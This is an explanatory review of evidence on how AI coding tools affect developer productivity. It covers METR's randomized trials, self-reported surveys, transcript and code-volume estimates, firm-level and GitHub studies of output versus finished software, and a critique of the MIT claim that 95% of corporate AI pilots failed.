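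If others did the same, the trial underestimated how much AI helped with their work as a whole. It could still be right about the tasks they submitted, and this participant found a slowdown on those plausible. Burckhardt thought that developers experienced with AI might instead have picked tasks that suited it, which could bias the result the other way. Becker and colleagues noted that short, clear tasks may be easier for AI but also easier for experts, so the overall effect is uncertain. They also could not rule out that programmers who rely heavily on AI had declined to take part. This became a much larger problem in the repeat trial, where METR found that more developers declined because they did not want to work without AI.

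There is a better answer to the objection that developers reported their own times. The researchers checked those times against the length of the recordings, and Newman reports that the result was similar when they counted the time until a developer submitted a pull request, or only the work before review.

AI may have made the work easier, but developers did not knowingly give up speed for that, because they believed AI had made them faster. After the trial, 69% of them continued to use Cursor, which suggests that they got something from it. One said that working with AI took less effort, while another noticed no difference. The trial measured time but not effort, so it cannot show whether any reduction in effort was worth the extra time.

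### High test scores and slower work

When the trial began, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. That seems to conflict with the slowdown on real issues from similar projects. One reason is that the benchmark uses automatic tests to judge solutions, while the developers in the trial had to write code that their projects would accept.

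METR's *Research Update* (2025), published that August, compared these two standards on 18 tasks from the trial. Fifteen came from stdlib and three from Hypothesis, a Python library for testing software. People had taken 20 minutes to four hours to complete each task, and 1.3 hours on average. METR gave each task to a simple agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then ran the human developer's tests, which the agent had not seen.

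The agent's code passed all the tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks to judge whether the project could merge it without substantial extra work. Four of the attempts had passed the tests, but none of the 15 was ready to merge. The table shows what was wrong with them.

| Problem | Failed the tests (11 attempts) | Passed the tests (4 attempts) |
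|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or incorrect | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or inadequate | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts out part of a text without splitting emoji, which can consist of several characters. Its function worked and passed all 26 tests. But it was longer than the human version, repeated work that an existing function in the project did, and came without adequate tests or documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix it.

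METR estimated that making the code ready to merge would take an average of 42 minutes across all 15 attempts, and 26 minutes for those that had passed the tests. Since 42 minutes is still much less than 1.3 hours, this repair time alone does not explain a slowdown. A developer must also write the prompt, wait, and read the code closely enough to see what is wrong. METR staff made the estimates, rather than the projects' developers, and METR called them very rough. The agent was also basic, and most software projects have lower standards than these two.

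The comparison shows that the tasks in the trial were not unusually hard for AI. A 38% success rate on tasks averaging 1.3 hours is close to the rate expected of a model with a time horizon of about an hour. The agent could often write the main part of the code but left the rest of the job undone.

In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four people who maintain projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 pull requests written by five models and 47 human-written ones that the projects had already merged. The reviewers did not know whether a person or an AI had written the code. They accepted only 68% of the human-written pull requests, so METR adjusted the models' results for this strictness. For example, a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower than on the automatic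 tests, and the reviewers would have rejected about half of the pull requests that passed those tests.

METR did not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, because they had only one attempt and could not respond to the reviewers as a human contributor normally would. It wrote that the gap made the 2025 slowdown "slightly less surprising".

Becker gave another reason a capable model may not save time. An AI might do the first half of a job faster than a person but be unable to do the second half, which depends on knowing how the first was done. The person then has to study the AI's work before continuing, and doing both halves by hand may be quicker. A benchmark that scores each task separately would count the first half as a success without measuring the time the person spends studying it.

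### What METR said the trial did not show

Becker and colleagues included a list of conclusions that people should not draw from their trial. They wrote that it gives no evidence that:

- AI fails to speed up many or most software developers, because these developers and projects may not be typical;
- AI fails to speed up work outside software;
- future models will fail to speed up these same developers on these same projects;
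- there was no better way to use the tools of early 2025;
- developers with much more experience of AI would also be slower;
- AI never helped the developers in the trial, since some of them did seem to work faster with it.

The researchers also thought that AI might greatly speed up work on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The likely causes of the slowdown would be weaker in these cases, because a new project has few unwritten rules and a newcomer lacks the expert knowledge that would make AI unnecessary. But the trial tested neither case, so it provides no evidence of a speedup in them.

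METR expected many people to see only the graph of the main result, so it used the graph's title and subtitle to describe the developers' experience, the size of their projects and the scale of the study. The study's date also mattered. The participant who had withheld tasks said in July 2025 that the newest models needed far less guidance than those he had used in February, and that it would soon be a mistake to cite the result as evidence about current tools. METR began a new trial with newer tools in August.

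## The second METR trial and developers' own estimates in 2026

METR designed the new trial to measure how AI's effect on developers changed as the tools improved. But by early 2026, so many developers disliked working without AI that METR no longer trusted the method it had used the year before (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*).

### A larger trial with newer tools

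The new trial produced data from 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. They worked on more than 800 tasks, over three times as many as before. The 47 new developers came from a wider range of open-source projects, some of them smaller and less mature. METR again decided at random which tasks allowed AI, but it cut the developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50.

The tools had also changed. During 2025, many open-source developers took up coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which edit files, run commands and correct their own work over many steps with little human input. METR gives these results, alongside that of the first trial:

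| Group | Change in task time with AI allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new confidence intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group. For returning developers, a task that takes an hour without AI could take from 37 to 65 minutes with it. Returning developers seem to have gained more than new ones, but the gap between the two estimates is only about one standard error.

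Chance is a less convincing explanation for the swing from +19% to −18%, which is a little over two standard errors if the two trials are independent. But only 10 of the original 16 developers returned, and they may not be typical of the group. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) warned about posts that presented the second trial as proof of an 18% productivity boost.

### Why METR distrusted the data

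A growing share of developers said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even if METR paid them to work on tasks they had chosen themselves. METR thinks the main cause was rising expectations of AI, but the pay cut probably contributed. One developer from the first trial felt torn between helping with the research and using AI. The developers who refused probably included many of those who gained most from AI, so leaving them out makes AI look less useful.

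Of the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI saves a little time on six of them and a lot on the other four:

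| Tasks | Time by hand | Time with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary tasks | 360 minutes | 324 minutes | 10% |
| Four tasks that suit AI | 240 minutes | 60 minutes | 75% |
| All ten | 600 minutes | 384 minutes | 36% |

If the developer submits only the six ordinary tasks, a perfectly run trial will measure a saving of 10%, although AI actually saves the developer 36%. Collecting more tasks from developers who choose them the same way would not correct the error.

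Some developers were also less likely to finish a task when they could not use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without it. If people give up on tasks that are going badly, the ones they finish without AI will be unusually quick, which again makes AI look worse. METR's adjustment for forecast length corrects for this only if developers foresaw which tasks would go badly.

Coding agents also made it harder to record time. A developer might spend 10 minutes instructing an agent, 40 minutes on something else while it runs, and 10 minutes checking the result. The task takes 20 minutes of the developer's attention but an hour from start to finish. A developer who logs the full hour makes AI look three times as slow as one who logs 20 minutes, so this problem could bias the result in either direction. Some developers also reported that the quality of their code, or the amount of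 testing and documentation, depended on whether they could use AI. METR thought these problems were less serious than the missing developers and tasks.

METR concluded that the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates. Mainly because of what participants had told it, METR thought developers were likely gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it called its own data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. In a progress report covering the same months, METR wrote more firmly that the data suggested recent models "cause material acceleration".

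The argument that the estimates are too low assumes that AI would have helped more with the missing work than with the work in the trial. Developers withheld tasks on which they expected AI to save a lot of time, and developers in the first trial had overestimated how much time it would save. But they had been fairly good at judging which tasks AI would help with more, and METR's published data can be used to check whether this was still true in the second trial.

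### Differences between tasks and developers

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found that AI reduced task time by 6% across the whole sample. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted, before the coin flip, that AI would save them at least an hour, and 5% on the others.

This supports METR's view that the withheld tasks would have raised the estimate. It also suggests that developers were still too optimistic, because a 12% saving amounts to an hour only on a task that takes more than eight hours without AI. The comparison is exploratory, since TFD tried several ways of dividing the tasks, chose one that gave a large difference, and did not calculate confidence intervals.

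TFD also estimated a separate effect for each developer, and the largest was a 25% saving. Its statistical model pulls each developer's estimate toward the average to limit the influence of a few tasks, so some developers may have gained more.

To see how much the missing work might matter, TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that AI would have helped them about as much as it helped the most favorable cases in the data. This raised the estimated saving to about 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favored a large effect and did not offer the figure as a best guess. Half is probably too high, since METR thought selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks. But cutting a task from 20 hours to two saves 90% of the time, much more than TFD's calculation allows for.

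### Speed and value

Some participants told METR that coding agents had changed which tasks they took on. Better timekeeping can't correct for this, because a person may do a new task very quickly with AI but gain little from doing it.

METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) explains this with an example. An engineer spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour, so the engineer produces four of each. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but does not help with documents. The engineer still divides the day equally, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

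There are two ways to calculate the engineer's uplift, or how much more the engineer achieves with AI than without it. The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, which gives an uplift of 1.33x. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, which gives 1.5x. The uplift in value is somewhere between these two figures:

$$\text{uplift on old tasks} \le \text{uplift in value} \le \text{uplift on new tasks}$$

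The figure for old tasks is too low because it leaves out the benefit of spending time differently now that pull requests take less time. The figure for new tasks is too high because it counts the four extra pull requests at an hour each, although the engineer did not think they were worth an hour when he or she had to write them by hand. If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.66, an uplift of 1.41x.

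The gap between these measures of uplift widens as AI improves. If AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one, the uplift is 1.67x on old tasks, 2.24x in value and 3x on new tasks. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. A huge time saving on these tasks may bring little value.

In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) derive the inequality for someone who divides time among tasks to get the most value. The inequality also requires people to know how much AI helps them with each task. The developers in METR's first trial did not know this, and someone who shifts work toward AI because they wrongly believe it is faster could end up producing less value than before.

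### What technical workers reported

For *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*, METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about AI's effect on the speed and value of their work. Respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had been programming for 12 years but had used coding agents for only seven months.

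The median respondent reported a speed gain of 3x. METR also asked about the value of respondents' work, meaning whatever they, their teams or their leadership would find valuable. Respondents had to estimate how many months they would have needed without AI to match the value of their last month's work, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they could have produced without AI. The median gains in value ranged from 1.4x to 2x, depending on the question.

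METR had expected speed gains to be larger than value gains, and was surprised that the gap was not wider. Speed can rise much more than value if, for example, an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that hardly matters but would have taken 120 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 156 hours (36 plus 120), so the speed gain is 3.9x.

Respondents thought AI had increased the value of their work by 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and they expected 2.5x in March 2027. METR considers gains of this size plausible but suspects people would give lower answers if they thought about the question longer.

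METR's own staff reported smaller value gains than any other group, which is one reason for doubt. METR tentatively suggests that its staff lowered their estimates because they knew about the first trial, though they may have lowered them too far, or may do work that AI helps with less.

METR also examined the seven people who claimed a gain of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two more described agents doing things that METR doubted the agents could do. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value. It could not judge the other two.

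The answers were also somewhat inconsistent. Someone who would need two months without AI to match one month's work should say that they could have produced half the value without it, but the two questions gave noticeably different results. METR removed only 10 people for poor-quality answers, although about two thirds of respondents gave at least one answer that its checks flagged as odd.

The sample may be unrepresentative too. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, which is consistent with a large productivity gain. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because most of the value of employees' work goes to their employers.

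The figure of 1.3x for March 2025 is close to what developers in the first trial believed at about that time, when they were getting only about 0.84 times as much done per hour. If the survey's respondents overestimated by the same proportion in 2026, their 2x would be about 1.3x. This calculation shows only how much such a bias could matter, because the respondents and the trial's developers are different people and the error may well have shrunk or grown.

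*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of studies of AI coding assistants, also found positive effects more often in people's perceptions than in objective measurements. It identified 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes.

METR recommends that companies wanting to track AI R&D acceleration ask about value instead of speed, and ask managers or productivity researchers rather than the people doing the work. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's evidence for assessing Anthropic that autumn included employee surveys.

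### Transcripts and lines of code

METR (2026) had also looked for a cheaper way to estimate uplift without asking anyone to give up AI. Amy Deng analyzed 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of METR's technical staff in January 2026. For each person and day, she calculated

$$\text{time savings factor} = \frac{\text{estimated time without AI}}{\text{time spent with AI}}$$

She measured the time spent with AI by counting the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message, with each period counted once even if several agents were running. She estimated the time without AI by having OpenAI's GPT-5 read a condensed transcript and judge how long an experienced engineer would need to produce the successful parts of the work. She told it to leave out failed attempts, abandoned work and time spent setting up agents.

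The savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. The person with the highest estimate, 11.6x, had an average of 2.3 main agents running at once and used Claude Code for 11 hours on a typical active day. The person with the lowest, 2.1x, rarely ran more than one agent and used Claude Code for little more than an hour. Running several agents at once may therefore save a lot of time, and METR's trials could easily miss that saving because they assigned and timed tasks one by one. But there were only seven people, and other differences between them could explain the pattern.

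Deng regards these figures as a soft upper bound on each person's true uplift, because they cover only work done with Claude Code, which people choose to use where they expect it to help. Someone who is four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings has an overall uplift of 2.5x.

Much of the work was also worth less than the time it would have taken by hand. When one person reviewed eight pull requests, they would not have done the equivalent of three and a half of them without AI, and these accounted for about 47% of the estimated time. The largest saving in the transcripts Deng examined, 196x, came from two messages that asked an agent to evaluate 23 software tools. GPT-5 estimated that this would take a person 13 hours, but few people would spend that long on it.

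GPT-5's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of 34 estimates by METR staff, and they tended to be too high. When Deng asked several colleagues how much faster Claude Code had made them on particular days, they all gave lower figures than her method did. Epoch AI, a research organization, used AI judges to estimate the effort behind the code of OpenAI's Codex, and it also treats the implied time savings as an upper bound.

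Counting lines of code raises similar problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimated what this implies for the total output of a researcher who used to spend half their time coding. In a standard economic model, that researcher's output is proportional to the square root of the amount of code, if everything else stays the same. Eight times as much code therefore gives an uplift of $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8x.

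That calculation assumes that each line is as useful as before. In METR's first trial, developers who completed tasks both with and without AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If AI has made Anthropic's code 1.83 times as long, a figure near the middle of that range, Kwa's estimates fall to around 2x. They would fall further if researchers also write a lot of code that contributes little to their research. Kwa's best guess was about 2.5x, but some colleagues at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion.

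### Comparing a new model with an older one

After the second trial, METR considered giving everyone the same task, so that developers could no longer choose what to submit. It tried a version of this in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing AI model further training. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5.

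People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason developers had refused to take part in the earlier trial. But this also means the pilot can't show how much faster people work with either model than without AI. The gain was also measured on a single task with an easily measured result, and may not carry over to the rest of a researcher's job.

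## What work records from large numbers of developers and firms show

METR's trials each covered fewer than 60 developers and only the tasks they agreed to submit. Payrolls, code logs and project trackers cover far more people and include work that developers would have kept out of a trial. These records can also show outcomes for a whole firm, such as whether it finishes more software or employs fewer people.

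The weakness of these records is that nobody assigned AI at random. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), which follows developers at one company for 28 months, cites research on 16,223 Microsoft engineers who submitted about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. AI may have caused the increase, but an engineer with a lot of code to write that week will probably use AI more and submit more pull requests even if the tool saves no time. To reduce this problem, three large studies compared changes in people's or firms' work after they adopted AI with changes over the same period for similar people or firms without it.

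### Chatbots and pay in Denmark

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots seemed likely to help, including software developers, accountants, journalists and teachers. They invited 115,000 people in late 2023 and again in late 2024, and received about 25,000 usable replies each time. The 2024 replies came from 7,000 workplaces. With the national statistics office, they linked the answers to monthly payroll records of each person's earnings and hours.

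In an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard reported that users saved an average of 25 minutes on days when they used a chatbot. The typical user used one only every three or four days, and users saved an average of 2.8% of their total working hours. The average ranged from 0.6% for teachers whose schools did not encourage AI use to 6.8% for marketing professionals whose employers did.

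Randomized trials in some of the same occupations had often found gains above 15%. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that the trials focused on jobs where chatbots help most, and that many workers lack the support that trial participants receive.

Chatbot users earned about 9% more than comparable non-users if their employer encouraged AI, and about 4% more if it did not. But they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed, so AI cannot explain the gap. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in users' pay since November 2022 with the change in non-users' pay. They found no difference, and with records up to June 2024 they ruled out average effects on pay or hours larger than 1%. The 2026 version, with records up to December 2024 and a revised analysis, rules out effects larger than 2%.

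They also found no detectable effect on pay among people who used chatbots daily or said they saved over an hour a day. Total employment at workplaces that encouraged AI did not change relative to other workplaces, and the data again rule out an effect larger than 2%.

These limits show that users did not receive all of a 2.8% gain as extra pay. But pay can stay flat while output rises, since an accountant who finishes a report 25 minutes early usually gets the same salary. At least 80% of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks. Some of the other tasks existed only because of AI, such as checking whether students had used a chatbot for their homework. Humlum and Vestergaard could not measure what these changes were worth to employers, because their financial data on firms ended in 2022.

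They also mention that workers may overestimate their time savings, citing METR's first trial. Among users, 97.7% said that chatbots had not affected their pay.

A comparison of users with non-users would miss anything that affected both groups equally, such as a fall in pay across an occupation. There was little sign of this, as the 11 occupations together kept a stable 20% share of Danish hours and earnings. However, the records end before coding agents became common, and most of the occupations involve little or no programming.

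### AI adoption at 718 firms

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) could follow software from the first line of code to the finished feature, using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The data covered about 300 million events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026, including code changes, calendar meetings and tasks in Jira, a widely used project tracker.

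The firms adopted AI at different times, which allowed Chen and Stratton to use a staggered difference-in-differences design. For example, suppose one firm adopts a coding agent in March and a similar firm waits until September. If commits are 30% higher in summer than in winter at the first firm and 10% higher at the second, the estimated effect of the agent is 20 percentage points, because the second firm shows roughly what would have happened without it. The actual estimate combines many such comparisons.

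This works only if the firms' output would have followed similar paths without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that when a firm adopts AI depends largely on how long it spends on legal approval, security checks and small-scale testing, which should have little to do with how fast it is growing. That is plausible, but a firm might also hurry to buy agents because it is about to build a large product, in which case its code would have increased anyway.

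The researchers looked separately at AI assistants, which suggest code or answer questions, and at agents:

| Measure of code written | Effect of assistants | Effect of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |

All three effects of agents were statistically significant, but for assistants only the rise in commits was. The figures are averages for a whole firm, including engineers who never used the tool, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

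Chen and Stratton measured finished software by counting the Jira issues and "epics" (whole projects or features) that firms resolved. Issues are resolved once the code is in use. Both counts rose slightly after adoption, but the increases were not statistically significant. For agents, the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. The true effect could be zero or 10%, but it was smaller than the increase in code. Firms might have started putting more work into each issue, which would hide a gain, so Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. They found no change in the average.

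They trace the gap for agents to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* also cites research showing that projects accept pull requests written by agents less often. Jellyfish, summarizing a preliminary version of Chen and Stratton's study, wrote that code quality did not seem to be suffering. These findings are compatible if the longer reviews maintained quality by catching the additional problems before the code went into use.

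Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on employment either. For AI agents, they could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total staff, but the number of engineers could have fallen by as much as 13.8%.

### How a bottleneck limits the gain

If writing code is 30% of the work and becomes twice as fast, total time falls by only 15%. More generally, if writing takes up a share $w$ of the work and AI makes it $k$ times as fast, the remaining time as a fraction of the original is

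$$T = (1-w) + \frac{w}{k}$$

With $w = 0.3$ and $k = 2$, $T$ is 0.85. Even if the AI wrote code instantly, $T$ could not fall below 0.7, because the other 70% of the work would take as long as before.

It may even take longer. The table shows a project that originally takes 100 hours, 20 of them for review, and what happens if AI-written code is also harder to review.

| Scenario | Writing | Review | Other work | Total hours |
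|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 30 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| Writing is twice as fast | 15 | 20 | 50 | 85 |
| Review also takes 50% longer | 15 | 30 | 50 | 95 |
| Review also takes twice as long | 15 | 40 | 50 | 105 |

In the last case, the project takes longer than it did without AI, although the code took half as long to write.

Reviewers are usually other people with limited time, so unreviewed work can also pile up. If a team writes 10 pull requests a day and can review 11, a 23% increase in writing produces 12.3 a day. The team can still review only 11, so its completed work rises by 10% and the backlog grows by 1.3 a day. The bottleneck need not be permanent, because the team could move some people from writing to reviewing or let AI do some of the checking.

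### From lines of code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured the same narrowing for individual developers. The researchers, at MIT and the Wharton School, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, combining public records of the developers' work with Microsoft's internal data on who used GitHub Copilot. They compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, the only kind of help Copilot offered in 2022; agents that work alongside a developer, such as Claude Code; and agents that work alone on a task and return a finished pull request.

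Developers often take up a new coding tool when they are about to write a lot of code. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer of similar past activity who had submitted a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They used the earlier year because developers who appeared not to use AI in 2025 might have been using it privately. They measured each developer's activity relative to their own average over the previous 11 weeks.

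The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A repository is the online home of a project, and a release is a packaged version of the software for others to use.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside | Agents working alone | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3x |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9x |
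| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5x |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5x |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3x |

Press accounts give different figures because they use different columns of the results. Quartz (2026) reported the effect of agents working alongside developers, which was 741% more code and 20% more releases. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reported the combined effect, which was 180% more coding activity (commits), 50% more projects and 30% more releases. The combined column adds up the separate effects, but the autocomplete estimates come from people who adopted it in 2022 and the agent estimates from people who adopted agents in 2025. No single group of developers in the data went through all three stages.

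The percentages are also averages of each person's own percentage change, which gives great weight to people who code only occasionally. The total increase in work is therefore smaller than the table might suggest. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2, and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but total output rises by only 11%. Agents working alongside developers raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter, who averaged about 21 commits a week.

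Demirer and colleagues tested whether their method would find gains from tools without AI. They read the data as showing no lasting effect from GitHub Pro, a paid subscription. Adoption of Docker, a tool for packaging software, was followed by a lasting rise in commits of about 23%. Docker may really help developers, but even if all of that rise came from people adopting tools at busy times, it would explain only a small part of the 109% rise for agents.

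Randomized evidence also supports the autocomplete estimate. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, covering 4,867 developers in total. Developers randomly given access to Copilot completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. No comparable trial supports the much larger estimates for agents.

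There is less evidence on releases than on commits, because most developers had published no release in the weeks before adoption and were left out of the calculation. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, but the estimated changes for users of GitHub's agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero.

### How far more code can replace human work

Demirer and colleagues explain why the gains shrink by treating software production as a series of stages. Each stage combines the output of the previous one with further effort, such as reviewing code or deciding what belongs in a release. How much the gains shrink depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input, such as code, can make up for a shortage of another, such as human effort. At an elasticity of zero, production needs the inputs in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs one frame and two wheels.

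If AI multiplies the output of one stage by $G_{s-1}$ and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage rises by a factor of

$$G_s = \big[\theta\, G_{s-1}^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\big]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the elasticity and $\theta$ is how strongly a small increase at one stage affects the next. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\theta = 0.75$, which make $\rho$ equal to −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, for which the formula gives a 54% rise in files, close to the measured 51%. Applying the formula four more times gives a 9% rise in releases, compared with the measured 10%.

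With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%. Agents working alongside developers raised releases by 20%, which suggests that agents also help with later stages, for example by summarizing changes for reviewers. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving closer to the finished product as the tools improve.

The elasticity is a rough estimate because it rests on six autocomplete results and assumes that every stage works the same way. Demirer and colleagues call the exercise suggestive. Padded code, rather than a shortage of human effort, may also explain some of the drop from lines to files. They reply that autocomplete users choose which suggestions to accept, but users can accept wordy suggestions too. Counting releases could also miss part of the gain if a project with monthly releases puts more features into each one instead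 of releasing more often.

Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at whether people were getting more software they wanted. Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New apps also increased on Google's stores for Android apps and browser extensions. Yet in all three stores, the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise, so the benefit to users did not grow in proportion to the number of apps. On Apple's store, where the study measured use by the number of ratings, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from 79% to 86% during 2025. The extra apps may be poor, or people may have limited time to find and try new ones.

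### Agreement and conflict with METR's trials

These studies and METR's trials all show that AI increases the amount of code much more than the amount of finished work. The time savings in METR's second trial would let returning developers do about 22% more per hour and new ones about 4% more. Those figures are uncertain, but they are much closer to the 20% rise in releases that Demirer and colleagues found, and to Chen and Stratton's upper limit of 12% for the increase in finished work, than to any of the increases in lines of code.

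These gains conflict with METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers down. Differences in experience probably explain part of the conflict, since Demirer and colleagues found smaller gains among more active developers, and METR had recruited developers who were experts on their own projects. But even the most active quarter of GitHub developers made many more commits with agents. Better models may explain some of the rest. Among early users of Claude Code, the effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, eight months after most of METR's first trial had ended. But better models cannot explain the gains from autocomplete in 2022, which came from a much weaker tool.

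METR timed tasks, while GitHub's records show weekly output but not hours worked, so more commits do not prove that each one took less time. A developer who needs 71 minutes instead of 60 for each task can still finish more in a week by spending more time coding, and might do so if AI makes the work less tiring.

METR's trials could also make AI look better for a team than it is, because they did not count the time colleagues spent reviewing the code. If AI-written code takes longer to review, as Chen and Stratton found, the extra review time offsets some of the time the developer saves.

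## The MIT report that 95% of company AI pilots failed

Code logs and project trackers can show whether firms finish more software, but not whether AI makes them money. Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The GenAI Divide* that companies had put $30–40 billion into generative AI and that 95% of organizations were getting "zero return".

The report came from Project NANDA, which grew out of the MIT Media Lab and develops technical standards that let AI agents find and work with one another. The lead author, Aditya Challapally, worked at Microsoft. His co-authors were Ramesh Raskar, a professor at MIT, Pradyumna Chari, a postdoctoral researcher there, and Chris Pease, a startup founder. They labeled their findings preliminary and named only one reviewer, Chari, who was also an author. In December 2025, MIT's media relations office confirmed that MIT researchers had been involved,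 but said the report was unpublished and had not been peer-reviewed.

Between January and June 2025, the team reviewed more than 300 AI projects that companies had made public, interviewed representatives of 52 organizations, and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. It did not name the organizations or say how it had chosen them.

Press reports gave larger numbers of interviews and survey respondents than the report itself. *MIT report: 95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing* (Estrada, 2025), the Fortune story that made the report famous, mentioned 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (Kahn, 2025) repeated those counts in Fortune three days later. Neither article explained why the counts differed from the report's.

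### Where the 95% comes from

The only data in the report that resemble the 95% figure are in a chart showing how many organizations had looked into AI tools, how many had run a pilot (a limited trial before regular use), and how many had successfully implemented them. The chart separates general chatbots such as ChatGPT from task-specific tools, which companies buy or build for a particular job, such as analyzing contracts.

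| Stage reached | General chatbots | Task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

Of every 100 organizations, then, five successfully implemented a task-specific tool. The other 95 consist of 40 that never investigated one, 40 that investigated but did not run a pilot, and 15 that ran a pilot without reaching success. Only those last 15 had a pilot that could have failed. Among the organizations that ran one, the success rate was

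$$\frac{5}{20} = 25\%$$

In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *'95% of AI Pilots Fail'* (2026), Rob Wiblin compared the headline to saying that 95% of people on a dating app have failing marriages, when 80% of them have never been on a date.

This calculation assumes that all the percentages in the chart are shares of the same group of organizations. Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, complained that the chart does not make this clear. But Challapally and colleagues also wrote that about 83% of chatbot pilots led to implementation, which is close to 40 divided by 50, or 80%. They must have divided the implementation share by the pilot share, and the same division gives 25% for task-specific tools. They left that figure out and reported a "95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions" instead.

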